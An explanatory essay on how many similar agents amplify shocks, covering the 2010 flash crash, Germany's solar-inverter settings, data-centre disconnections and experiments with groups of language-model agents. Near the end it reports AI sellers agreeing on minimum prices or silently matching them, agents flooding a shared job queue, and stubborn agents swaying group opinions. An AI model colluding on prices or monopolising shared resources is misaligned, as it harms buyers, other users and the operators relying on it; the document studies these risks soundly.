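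Similar strategies increase the imbalance between buying and selling. If 1,000 traders each buy or sell $1 million of shares for unrelated reasons, their trades mostly cancel, and the typical imbalance is about $32 million ($1 million times the square root of 1,000). If they all follow a rule to sell after the same fall in price, the imbalance is $1 billion. The traders don't need to know about each other, because they all react to the same price.

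A sale moves the price further when liquidity is thin. Kirilenko and colleagues estimated that roughly 500 contracts were usually available at the best price. If each of the next prices had as many, a sale of 1,100 contracts would move the E-mini by two or three of its minimum price steps, which are a quarter of a point each. According to CME Group, sales of 1,100 contracts by several participants in the half-second before the pause moved it 51 steps, about 20 times as far.

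When prices swing, a market maker may stop buying and remove its offers to buy from the order book. The next sale then moves the price further, which gives other market makers a reason to stop buying too.

We cannot calculate the gain, g, on 6 May from the model, because nobody can measure how far Waddell & Reed's sale would have lowered the price in a calm market. If it would have lowered the price by 1 percent, a fall of 5 percent implies a g of 0.8.

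### The dispute over the cause

The joint report emphasised the large sale in an already stressed market. Kirilenko and colleagues supply evidence that the sale was too large for the usual middlemen. They examined every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, made by more than 15,000 accounts. While the price was falling, investors making lasting sales sold about 34,000 more contracts than those making lasting purchases bought. The net holdings of high-frequency traders never exceeded about 4,000 contracts, and those of the slower market makers never exceeded 1,500. Most of the excess went to other traders, including the arbitrageurs, who passed the selling pressure on to the stock market.

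But Waddell & Reed had sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts when the exchange paused trading. According to the joint report, the program sold the rest by about 2:51, while prices were rising rapidly. The program therefore sold similar amounts during the fall and the recovery, so the effect of its selling must have depended heavily on how many buyers there were.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because they traded far more often than other middlemen and kept their holdings small. These accounts made up about 34 percent of trading volume in the three days before the crash. On 6 May their share fell to 29 percent, although they traded more contracts in total because the market was so busy.

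Kirilenko and colleagues then compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in price, and found that the relationship did not change significantly as prices fell. The fast traders had always tended to buy just before small rises and sell just before small falls, and had always sold soon after buying. On 6 May they bought as the price began to fall, reached their usual limits, and sold about 2,000 contracts as prices dropped sharply again shortly before the pause.

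The fast traders therefore did not start the crash by suddenly changing their behaviour, but this does not show that they were harmless. Selling 2,000 contracts quickly is routine when the order book is full, but it has a much larger effect when offers to buy only 1,000 remain. The study covers completed trades, not orders that traders cancelled, and a link between holdings and prices cannot establish which caused the other.

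The slower market makers did change their behaviour. Their purchases and sales no longer followed price movements in the usual way, and the joint report found that fewer of them were active during parts of the crash. No rule in the E-mini market required anyone to keep offering to buy, and it was sensible for each of them to pull back from a market that was falling for no known reason.

#### Navinder Sarao's false orders

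Five years later, US authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a bedroom in his parents' house in London, of spoofing. Sarao had placed large orders to sell E-minis and cancelled them before anyone could accept them. Spoofing is illegal because it makes other traders think there is more selling pressure than there is. The complaint announced by the CFTC (2015) alleged that Sarao's program had put close to $200 million of downward pressure on the price for more than two hours and contributed to the conditions that led to the crash.

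Sarao pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud (CFTC, 2016). In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention; he had already spent four months in jail (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). The convictions establish that Sarao deceived other traders, but not that the deception caused the crash.

Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that Sarao's orders caused the crash. They measured how prices on 34 days responded to orders like his, placed several steps away from the current price. By their estimate, adding 2,400 such contracts lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.000135 percent, compared with the 5 percent fall in the crash. The timing does not fit well either, because Sarao's program cancelled its orders at about 2:40, before the steep fall, although he kept placing other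 large orders until about 2:45.

The estimate by Aldrich and colleagues is an average over mostly ordinary days, and false orders might matter more in a market already close to crashing. They accept that they cannot rule out that some programs watched for such orders and withdrew from the market because of them. They add that, in such a complex market, any of the millions of actions that day could have set off the fall. If so, removing Sarao would have removed one possible trigger and left the market just as fragile. Unlike the other participants, Sarao was not harmless on his own, but the crash could have happened without anyone like him.

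### A simulated market with too few ordinary traders

Aldrich and colleagues also built a small simulated market to show how a crash could happen without news or false orders. It has two fast traders and a third participant, representing everyone else, who buys, sells and places orders at random. The fast traders do the same until the price has moved at least two steps in one direction. After a fall of that size, they fill every buy order at the best price and then place new orders one step lower. After a rise, they do the opposite.

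The table gives the share of 100 runs that crashed, meaning that the price swung more than 5 percent within a minute. Each run covers about 17 minutes of trading. In the last column, sales make up 54 percent of ordinary traders' trades instead of 50, to imitate Waddell & Reed's program.

| Share of actions by ordinary traders | Crashes, balanced trading | Crashes, more selling |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 2% |
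| 70% | 11% | 22% |
| 60% | 45% | 54% |
| 50% | 53% | 68% |
| 10% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 100% |

The fast traders follow the same rule in every row. Random orders from ordinary traders soon interrupt a run of falling prices if there are many such traders, but with few of them, the two fast traders sell to each other at lower and lower prices. Crashes go from absent to common as the ordinary traders' share drops from 80 to 60 percent, and the extra selling makes crashes more frequent at almost every level.

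The simulation shows that a market's stability can depend on the mix of traders even if no trader changes strategy. Aldrich and colleagues do not offer it as an accurate description of high-frequency trading. They chose a rule that follows falling prices, so the simulation cannot show that real programs do so.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

Traders can also affect each other through what they own. In the week of 6 August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose shares by formula, suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares that their formulas rated as good value, and borrowed and sold shares rated as poor value. This should have protected them from a general fall in the market, because gains on the shares they had borrowed and sold would offset losses on the shares they had bought.

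When a fund needed to reduce its risk, it sold its good-value shares and bought back the shares it had borrowed and sold. Other funds with similar formulas held many of the same positions, so these trades lowered the prices of shares they owned and raised the prices of shares they had borrowed. As their losses grew, those funds had to cut their positions too.

Khandani and Lo (2011), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, attribute the losses to funds cutting positions from July onwards and to market makers temporarily withdrawing money from 8 August. In the model's terms, the cuts raised the sales that followed a loss, and the withdrawal raised the effect of each sale. They date a small wave of selling to between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and a larger one to the morning of 6 August.

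Khandani and Lo's evidence is indirect because they did not have the funds' trading records. Instead, they simulated portfolios based on five common ways of valuing shares and looked for signs of forced selling in the portfolios' returns. They also simulated a simple market-making strategy and found that it lost money that week, which would have given real market makers a reason to withdraw.

An earlier paper by Khandani and Lo quotes David Viniar, then chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". If daily returns followed a bell curve, we wouldn't expect even one such move in the lifetime of the universe. A much more likely explanation is that the estimates of normal variation were wrong for that week, because they came from periods when similar funds were not all selling at once.

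The losses built up over days, whereas the E-mini fell and recovered in minutes. A price loop can form slowly, though a fast one is harder to interrupt.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move too far or too fast. The one that stopped the E-mini pauses trading for five seconds when the exchange's computer finds that a chain of stop-loss orders would move the price by more than 6 points. Traders can still place, change and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then sets the price at which trading resumes. The pause gives new buyers time to add orders before the next sale, so that each sale triggers less further selling.

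The events of 6 May are some of the best evidence that pausing trading can work. The E-mini had lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes, and it began to recover almost immediately after a five-second pause. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling. Within two weeks, the SEC proposed pausing trading in individual shares that moved 10 percent or more in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*.

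Still, this was a single case, and Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible reason for the recovery. During the crash, some reports of share trades reached the public record late, so old prices appeared alongside current ones. Shortly after the pause, the delay passed 90 seconds and the system began to label these reports as late. Traders who had withdrawn because they distrusted the data may then have returned. The pause could also have been necessary for the recovery but not enough to cause it. Aldrich and colleagues called this idea preliminary.

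Later evidence on trading pauses is less encouraging. On 24 August 2015, the E-mini fell by its 5 percent limit before the stock market opened, and the exchange paused trading in it from 9:25 to 9:30 a.m. The largest fund that tracks the same index still opened 5.2 percent down, according to an SEC report reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*. A pause cannot reverse a fall that reflects what investors now think shares are worth. It can also leave related markets without a price they rely on. An analysis published by the SEC found that when trading in a fund paused, options on that fund went without firm offers for longer than options on other funds, even after allowing for the pause itself. Part of the difference may be because the funds that paused were already in the most trouble.

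Traders may also hurry to sell before a pause stops them, so falling prices trigger more selling as they near the limit. China introduced circuit breakers for its whole stock market in January 2016. A 5 percent fall paused trading, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. Once prices had fallen 5 percent, traders had a strong reason to sell before the fall reached 7 percent. The circuit breakers halted trading on two of the first four days, and the regulator then suspended them.

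### Experiments with AI traders

The trading programs of 2010 followed much narrower rules than large language models do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board tested whether such models imitate each other by repeating classic herding experiments with them in place of people. Each trader receives a private hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did and decides whether to trade. The models relied on their own hints more than human participants had, and followed the crowd less. When explicitly instructed to maximise profit, however, they could be led to herd in situations where herding was profitable.

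This is reassuring about imitation, but the traders in the experiment received separate hints, which leaves out the coupling that matters most in the price model. Many copies of one model that read the same news could all decide to sell without paying attention to each other. Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025) raises this possibility in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, which simulates a stock market with language models as the traders. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira warns that similar instructions could lead many models to trade in the same direction.

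Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025) studied a different danger, collusion, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*. Their simulated traders learned by trial and error and came to earn more than they could have in a competitive market, without communicating or being told to cooperate. In some conditions, they learned to respond to price changes in ways that punished aggressive trading. In others, a shared bias in learning made all of them trade too cautiously. Such collusion makes prices less informative, but it is not a crash, and traders who all hold back could even make some price movements smaller.

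Financial authorities are more concerned that firms will behave similarly under stress. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that wider use of AI could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and amplify shocks. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, had listed the same risk in 2024, along with dependence on a few suppliers. Its 2025 report on AI in finance found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring its use and lacked good data.

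The experiments measured how AI traders behaved in artificial markets, and the authorities described what might happen in real ones, but neither measured how much a live market with AI traders amplifies a fall in prices (its gain). To estimate this, regulators would need to know how much these systems sell after a given fall, how closely their sales coincide, and how many buyers remain at those times.

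## Solar panels and data centres that disconnect together

Electricity grids, like stock exchanges, rely on automatic safeguards. Solar panels and data centres disconnect when they detect an abnormal supply, and a single disconnection has little effect on the grid. If thousands disconnect at the same reading, they can disturb the grid more than the fault that triggered them.

### Frequency as a shared medium

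Mains electricity alternates at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 hertz in North America. The large generators on a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is practically the same across the grid. Every device that supplies or draws power shifts the frequency very slightly, and any device can measure it.

A grid stores very little electricity, so supply has to match demand from second to second. If people use more power than the power stations are producing, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning generators. They slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up. Because the energy in a spinning generator grows with the square of its speed,

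change in frequency per second = frequency × imbalance ÷ (2 × energy stored in the generators)

If the generators on a European-sized grid store 1,500 gigajoules of kinetic energy, a sudden shortage of 3 gigawatts (GW), the output of three or four large power stations, lowers the frequency by 0.05 hertz every second. Operators therefore keep a reserve of plants that can change their output within seconds. In continental Europe, this reserve can cover a sudden loss of up to 3 GW. If the loss is much larger, the frequency keeps falling until automatic systems cut off customers or the grid fails.

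### Germany's 50.2-hertz problem

An inverter converts the direct current from solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Until 2011, German rules made the inverters of small solar installations switch off when the grid's frequency reached 50.2 hertz. This was sensible for a single installation, because a frequency that high means the grid has too much power, and switching off reduces the surplus.

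The *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011) by FNN, the German forum that sets technical rules for grids, lists about 315,000 installations that needed new settings. Together they had a capacity of about 9 GW, an average of 29 kW each. If 10,000 of them had switched off at once in full sun, they would have used up a tenth of the European reserve. About 105,000, a third of the installations, would have used up all of it.

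The German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services* makes the same comparison, 9 GW against 3 GW. NS Energy puts the possible loss higher, at more than four times the 3 GW limit, apparently because it counts most of the country's solar capacity and not only the installations due for a refit.

Switching off could do harm by removing too much power at once. Suppose a surplus of 3 GW pushes the frequency up to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. Losing 3 GW of solar power would correct the surplus, but losing 9 GW would create a shortage of 6 GW, twice what the reserve can cover. On a dull day, with the panels producing a third of their capacity, the same settings would remove exactly the 3 GW needed.

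Germany's grid frequency had already reached 50.2 hertz twice, according to NS Energy, during the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006. Both happened at night, when solar panels produce nothing, and Germany had far fewer panels then. The grid's survival was therefore no evidence that the disconnection rule was safe.

### Staggered settings

FNN's study compared several remedies. Many inverters could reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose, as conventional power stations do. Others could only switch off completely, so engineers would set different types to shut down at different frequencies. The table shows why staggering these shutdowns works, again assuming a 3 GW surplus and 9 GW of solar power at full output. It assumes that the groups switch off one after another until the surplus is gone.

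| Shutdown settings | Solar power lost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50.2 hertz | 9 GW | Shortage of 6 GW |
| Two groups of 4.5 GW | 4.5 GW | Shortage of 1.5 GW |
| Ten groups of 0.9 GW | 3.6 GW | Shortage of 0.6 GW |

With staggered settings, the overshoot can't exceed the output of one group. The first few groups to disconnect remove the surplus, and the frequency stops rising before it reaches the remaining groups' settings. Staggering doesn't require any inverter to be more reliable or better informed. The danger came from giving them all the same setting, which made a safeguard meant for each inverter disconnect all of them at once. Many instances of one AI model might similarly all make the same decision on the same signal.

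The inverters also had to reconnect gradually, since 9 GW reconnecting at once would create a new surplus. In one of FNN's options, they reconnect only after the frequency has fallen to 50.05 hertz, and in another they wait 30 seconds.

In 2012 the German government required new settings for new and existing installations. Changing the settings on one inverter is simple, but hundreds of thousands needed the change. pv magazine (2014) reported that about 200,000 installations had the new settings by August 2014. The work had fallen behind schedule because it involved so many grid operators, owners, installers and manufacturers. Installations of 10 kilowatts or less were exempt. This exemption is safe only while their combined output stays well within the reserve.

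Inverters that respond in stages have been mandatory across Europe since 2018, according to Clean Energy Wire, and in some cases they have helped to steady the grid's frequency.

### Northern Virginia, 10 July 2024

Data centres draw power instead of supplying it, so the grid has a surplus when they disconnect. Northern Virginia has an exceptionally large concentration of them. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a high-voltage line there and caused a short circuit. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability rules for the continent's main grids, and its *Incident Review* reconstructs what followed the short circuit.

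Most faults on power lines are brief, so automatic controls disconnect a faulty line and then try to reconnect it. This fault was permanent, so each attempt caused another short circuit, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. The protection system cleared every fault correctly, within 66 milliseconds.

A data centre has batteries to carry its computers through a dip like that. Many centres also count the dips, because several in a row suggest that worse may follow. NERC's slides on the incident call this "3 strikes you're out". Typically, after three dips in one minute, the centre switches to its own backup supply and stays there until somebody reconnects it by hand.

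| Dip | Seconds after the first | Dips in the past minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 2 |

About 1,260 megawatts (MW) of demand left the grid at the third dip and did not return for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all from data centres. The frequency rose to 60.047 hertz, and the voltage rose enough that operators had to lower it, but neither reached a dangerous level.

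NERC attributes most of the loss to the interaction between the line's repeated reconnection and the data centres' counting of dips. Both are ordinary precautions. A data centre that waited for five dips in a minute would not have reached its limit, and a longer pause between attempts to reconnect the line could also have kept the count below three. Mixed settings would have helped less than in Germany, because the dips came from the faulty line and would have continued however many data centres had already disconnected.

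### Disconnections that cause more disconnections

Another fault in the same area caused a similar loss in February 2025, and a much larger one followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and many other eastern states, lost about 3,800 MW, nearly 4 percent of its total demand at the time. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* describes two waves. First, 2,970 MW of data-centre demand left after a line fault that the protection system had again cleared normally. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, and the high voltage made another 1,099 MW leave. (The waves add up to slightly more than the overall loss, perhaps because some demand had already returned.)

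The first wave triggered the second with a gain of about 0.37. Because the gain was below 1, the loop died out. Operators brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. If more centres had been sensitive to high voltage, the second wave would have been larger.

On 28 April 2025, a loop of this kind contributed to a blackout in Spain and Portugal. *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, presents the findings of an expert panel. Generators supplying 355 MW disconnected near Granada, followed 19 seconds later by 727 MW in Badajoz and, after one more second, by 928 MW across several provinces. Many of these plants had been holding the voltage down, so each loss raised it and pushed others past their limits. The whole peninsula lost power soon afterwards. The panel found that many protection settings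 broke the rules or did not suit the needs of the grid, and POWER Magazine reports that some plants disconnected at voltages below the required limits. The panel named no single cause, and also blamed weak voltage control and equipment that operators had to switch by hand.

The Spanish plants were not all set to disconnect at the same voltage, but the grid still collapsed. Staggered settings work for solar inverters at high frequency because each group that disconnects lowers the frequency, moving it away from the next group's setting. In Spain, each plant that disconnected raised the voltage towards the next plant's setting, so the different settings only spread the disconnections out over time. To stop such a cascade, plants have to stay connected through larger disturbances, or something else has to hold the voltage down.

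### New rules for data centres

After the 2024 incident, NERC asked grid companies how they were dealing with large new customers and found that most lacked adequate procedures for data centres. On 4 May 2026 it issued an alert at its highest level, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*, with seven "essential actions". These include collecting data centres' protection settings, working out which faults could make many of them disconnect at the same time, and installing devices to record what happens. Companies had to reply to the alert but did not have to carry out the actions.

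The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the US grid, wanted more certainty than voluntary timelines could give. Its order *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), issued on 16 July, six days before the 3,800 MW loss, required NERC to file the first binding standards by the end of the year.

*Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026) reports that the standards passed their final industry ballot in October and that NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November. The standards cover sites of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. This first set has no ride-through requirements for voltage or frequency, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

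PJM has asked FERC to let it act sooner. Its proposal of 16 November would apply ride-through rules to large data centres from 16 January 2027 and give existing ones at least a year to comply, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026). PJM already serves about 10 GW of demand from these data centres and expects up to 30 GW more by 2030. If demand quadrupled and the same share disconnected after a fault, a loss of 3,800 MW would become about 15,000 MW.

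### Power swings from AI training

AI training can also disturb a grid while every data centre stays connected. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips (GPUs) that work on the same calculation. The chips compute, pause to exchange results and resume at the same time, so their power demand rises and falls together.

*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) works through an example with the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Each chip draws 700 watts when busy and about 100 when idle. Allowing for losses in the power supply, each chip changes the demand on the grid by 667 watts, and 100,000 chips switching together change it by 66.7 MW. The main wave in this demand, which repeats once per training cycle, has an amplitude of 24.9 MW. If the chips cycled independently, the square-root rule would reduce that amplitude to about 0.08 MW.

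How fast a data centre's power demand swings matters as well as how far. A training cycle often takes between one and ten seconds. Generators in distant parts of a large grid can swing against each other at similar rates, between 0.1 and 1 hertz, so a training run could make them resonate. Grid monitoring has linked AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz, according to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025). But most of the published work relies on simulation, and *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) notes a lack of real-world data on these swings.

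*Do Co-Located AI Training Jobs Synchronize?* (2026) considers whether separate training runs could synchronize. It rules out grid frequency as the cause because the chips run on their own clocks and take their timing from the training program. A shared power limit is a more plausible cause, since runs that reach it together also slow down together.

Staggering the chips' work is difficult because they need each other's results before they can continue, so engineers smooth the demand instead. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a program that removed the training pulses from a large cluster's demand by drawing extra power during the dips, although this extra power does no useful computing. *EasyRider* (2026) uses batteries and electrical filters on each rack of chips. When the power drawn by a prototype rack suddenly fell by 80 percent, the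 demand on the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds.

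## Experiments with groups of AI agents

AI agents can affect each other through what they write as well as through prices or power demand. An agent may change its answer because of messages, votes or code it reads from other agents, and they may then read its answer. Researchers study this by giving simple tasks to groups of language models, usually many instances of one model. A few studies have varied the group size, but most compare a single agent with a group of one fixed size. That comparison can show that a group behaves differently, but not the group size at which the difference begins.

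### Agreeing on a word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly selected agents each choose one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five turns, and its instructions don't mention a wider group. The shared medium is the words in circulation, because every choice enters another agent's memory and can influence what that agent chooses next.

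Running a language model for thousands of agents would be very expensive, so the researchers measured how one instance responds and simulated the rest. A language model writes by scoring every possible next piece of text and turning the scores into probabilities. The researchers gave the model a history of past turns, asked which word to play, and recorded its scores for the two words at the point where it would answer. A turn has four possible outcomes, so a memory of up to five turns can hold 1,365 histories. With the probabilities for all of them, a computer can simulate a large population by looking up each choice.

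To check the method, they asked the model Phi-4 for an actual answer 1,000 times for each of 64 histories. The answers differed significantly from the stored probabilities for four histories, about as many as chance would produce. Simulated groups also closely matched groups of real agents in the three cases they compared.

One experiment simulated groups of 24 agents with four models and 11 pairs of words. Some groups amplified a preference that single agents already had, such as one for "Mexican" over "American". Other groups developed a preference that single agents lacked. Single agents running GPT-4o had no preference between "White" and "African", but groups of them settled on "African" more often. Groups could also reverse a preference. Single agents running Llama 3.1 favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of 24 settled on "gay".

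Larger groups were more predictable. As groups of GPT-4o agents grew, the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63 percent to 72, 98 and finally 100 percent. For every combination of model and word pair that reached agreement, all runs ended on the same word once the group exceeded a certain size. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

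The square-root rule helps explain this. Suppose one word has a built-in advantage of 2 percentage points. In a group of 24, chance typically shifts the share of first choices by about 10 points, so it can easily outweigh the advantage. In a group of 10,000, chance shifts the share by only half a point, so the advantage determines the outcome.

Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a trial with five agents would have confirmed the preference found in a single agent. The reversal is possible because an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, is a poor predictor of how it later responds to other agents' choices. The researchers calculated that in a very large Llama population, agreement on "gay" is stable, and a few agents that start using "straight" will switch back. Agreement on "straight" is unstable under the same calculation, because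 if a few agents start using "gay", their number grows.

This is one of the few experiments to measure a threshold in the number of agents, and the agents were harmless alone. But at 10,000 agents, a tendency already present in smaller groups becomes certain to prevail, which is different from the instability of a crowded bridge. The harm is also mild, a bias in the choice of words. For two word pairs, Llama groups instead became less likely to reach any agreement beyond a certain size.

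### Following a majority

Agents may respond to a whole group at once instead of one partner at a time. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2025), each agent sees a list showing which letter, k or z, every other agent supports, and replies with the letter it wants to support. The choice is arbitrary and harmless, and the list is the shared medium. The agents have no memory of earlier rounds.

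For nearly all the models tested, the chance that an agent picks the first letter follows the same curve:

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β × m) + 1]

Here m is the share of the group supporting the first letter minus the share supporting the second, so a split of 60 to 40 gives 0.2. The function tanh is S-shaped, rises from −1 to 1 and nearly equals its input when the input is near 0. β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority, and an agent with a β of 0 picks at random.

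When a group leans slightly one way, by an amount m, agents who choose again lean the same way by about β × m on average. So β is the gain of this feedback loop, and the transition comes at β = 1. The table shows what the formula implies for a large group.

| β | Chance of joining a 60% majority | Where the group settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | No lasting majority |
| 1.0 | 60% | No lasting majority |
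| 1.5 | 65% | 93% on one side |
| 2.0 | 69% | 98% on one side |
| 3.0 | 77% | 99.7% on one side |

De Marzo and colleagues counted a group as coordinated only when all its agents agreed, so a lasting majority was not enough. Even when nearly all agents agree, an agent choosing again picks the other letter with a probability of about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents has an average of about N·e^(−2β) dissenters. This average falls below one when β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

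A larger group therefore needs a stronger majority force to coordinate, but for most of the models the force weakened as the list grew longer. At the critical size, the force is just strong enough. This size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, all released by 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could still coordinate at 1,000, the largest group tested.

Above this critical size, the agents become practically unable to reach a common choice. On a bridge, by contrast, adding people beyond the critical number makes a common movement grow. A large group of these older models would be safer than a small one if the danger is that all the agents do the same thing, but more dangerous if they need to agree to avoid a collision.

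Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, objects that the limit reflects how well a model perceives a weak majority in a long list, not how groups form opinions. Itkin repeated the measurements with six models. All six recognised a 75-to-25 majority at every group size, but some had trouble with narrower majorities as the list grew. When Itkin added the vote count to GPT-4o's instructions, the model's majority force stopped falling with group size. The newer models Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 counted perfectly without help and showed no critical size.

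Adding the count also made the instructions a sentence longer, which could have affected the answers. But when GPT-4o only had to say which letter was more common, not choose one itself, its ability to do so did not decline with group size either. The evidence for Itkin's explanation is fairly good, though the critical sizes remain uncertain. Itkin puts GPT-4o's critical size at about 900 instead of 80, and does not claim that the two sets of figures are comparable.

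Part of the gap comes from how coordination is defined. Itkin counts a group as coordinated if a majority lasts, which only requires β to stay above 1. A DeepSeek model had a steady β of about 1.9, so its groups have no size limit under this definition. They would settle with about 97 percent of agents on one side. If coordination requires full agreement, the same β gives a limit of about 45 agents.

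If Itkin is right, the limit offers little protection where the medium itself combines the agents' actions. A bridge deck adds up everyone's pushes and a market price adds up everyone's trades, so agents can respond to the total without reading a list.

### Alike without influencing each other

Instances of one model can also agree simply because they are alike. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, separated this from influence by placing agents on a square grid. Each agent saw whether its four neighbours said yes or no and was asked which answer it would like to give. De Nobili then fitted a formula to the replies:

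log-odds of yes = 2 × (h + J × k)

Here k is the number of neighbours answering yes minus the number answering no, J is the strength of their influence, and h is the model's own bias towards yes. In all three small models tested, h was much larger than J. For Llama 3.1 8B at its least random setting, h was about 2.8 and J about 0.35. By the formula, an agent with four neighbours answering no would still answer yes 94 percent of the time.

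The grids held from 100 to about 1,200 harmless agents. As De Nobili made the answers more random, agreement faded without the genuine transition that strong influence between neighbours would produce. De Nobili found no critical number of agents. The experiment shows that agreement among copies can be weak evidence that they are right, because asking 100 copies may be little better than asking one copy 100 times.

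Isolating agents stops them from influencing each other, but they can still all do the same thing, like Germany's solar inverters. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several examples. In one experiment, 30 agents running the same model started work on a computer game at the same time. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another, each agent in a group received an open-ended request to build something impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program.

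A name causes harm only when several agents need it at once. The agents had apparently picked the same name before seeing each other's choices, so their shared medium, the code repository, did not cause the agreement. Anthropic expects agents' choices to be less uniform in real use, where agents have different instructions and histories and run different models.

Similar choices did more damage when the agents competed for something scarce. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

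Each agent was only trying to do its own work, and the queue was the medium they shared. This case resembles the bridge more closely than the branch names do, because the obvious response to a crowded queue is to ask more often. But Anthropic did not measure whether agents sent more requests as the queue filled, or how many agents it takes to flood the system. It may not take many, since 22 programs each sending 30 requests a second would reach 2.4 million requests in about an hour.

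Anthropic varied the number of agents in the game-building experiment from 10 to 80 and measured the share of their proposed code changes that ended up in the shared version. For two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, this share fell steeply as the group grew. Groups of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes, but few reached the shared version, often because the changes conflicted. With newer models, most changes did. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents achieved this mainly by keeping to their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents also shared files successfully. The decline in the older models shows that group size can affect the outcome, but Anthropic did not identify a threshold, and the harm was wasted work.

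Similar agents may also stop competing. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, each with the same costs and instructions to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The list was their shared medium, as the market price was for the simulated traders that learned to collude. A test of a single agent could not have revealed this behaviour, because a lone seller has no other prices to match. Anthropic does not report whether the matching begins or breaks down at a particular number of sellers.

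### A committed minority

The agents in these experiments all ran under the same conditions. Other researchers have added a few agents that never change their answer, to find out how many it takes to change the answers of the rest.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, extended the majority formula to opinions on which a model has a preference:

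P(m) = ½ × {tanh[β × (m + h)] + 1}

As in De Nobili's formula, h is the preference. The experiments tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, using groups of 50 agents. When a group of Gemma 3 27B agents started evenly divided between gender self-identification and classification by biological sex, it settled on self-identification. When 90 percent of the agents started in favor of classification by biological sex, the group almost always kept that view. On renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's groups chose renewable energy however the agents' opinions were split at the start.

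The formula shows how strong a preference the majority can override. With a β of 2, a group can remain stuck on the less favoured opinion even if its agents would choose the other opinion 74 percent of the time when the group is evenly divided. With a β of 3, the figure is 93 percent. More than 60 percent of the opinion pairs fell within this range for Gemma, 60 percent for Gemini and 30 percent for ChatGPT.

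To move a group, the researchers added stubborn agents and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents shifted the 50 ordinary ones, which kept the new view after the stubborn agents were removed. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change. The 35 stubborn agents made up 41 percent of the group of 85, although the paper describes the numbers needed as small. The ordinary group stayed at 50, so the threshold refers to the number of stubborn agents. The paper calls a group "misaligned" whenever it holds an opinion contrary to its agents' own preference, which need not be harmful.

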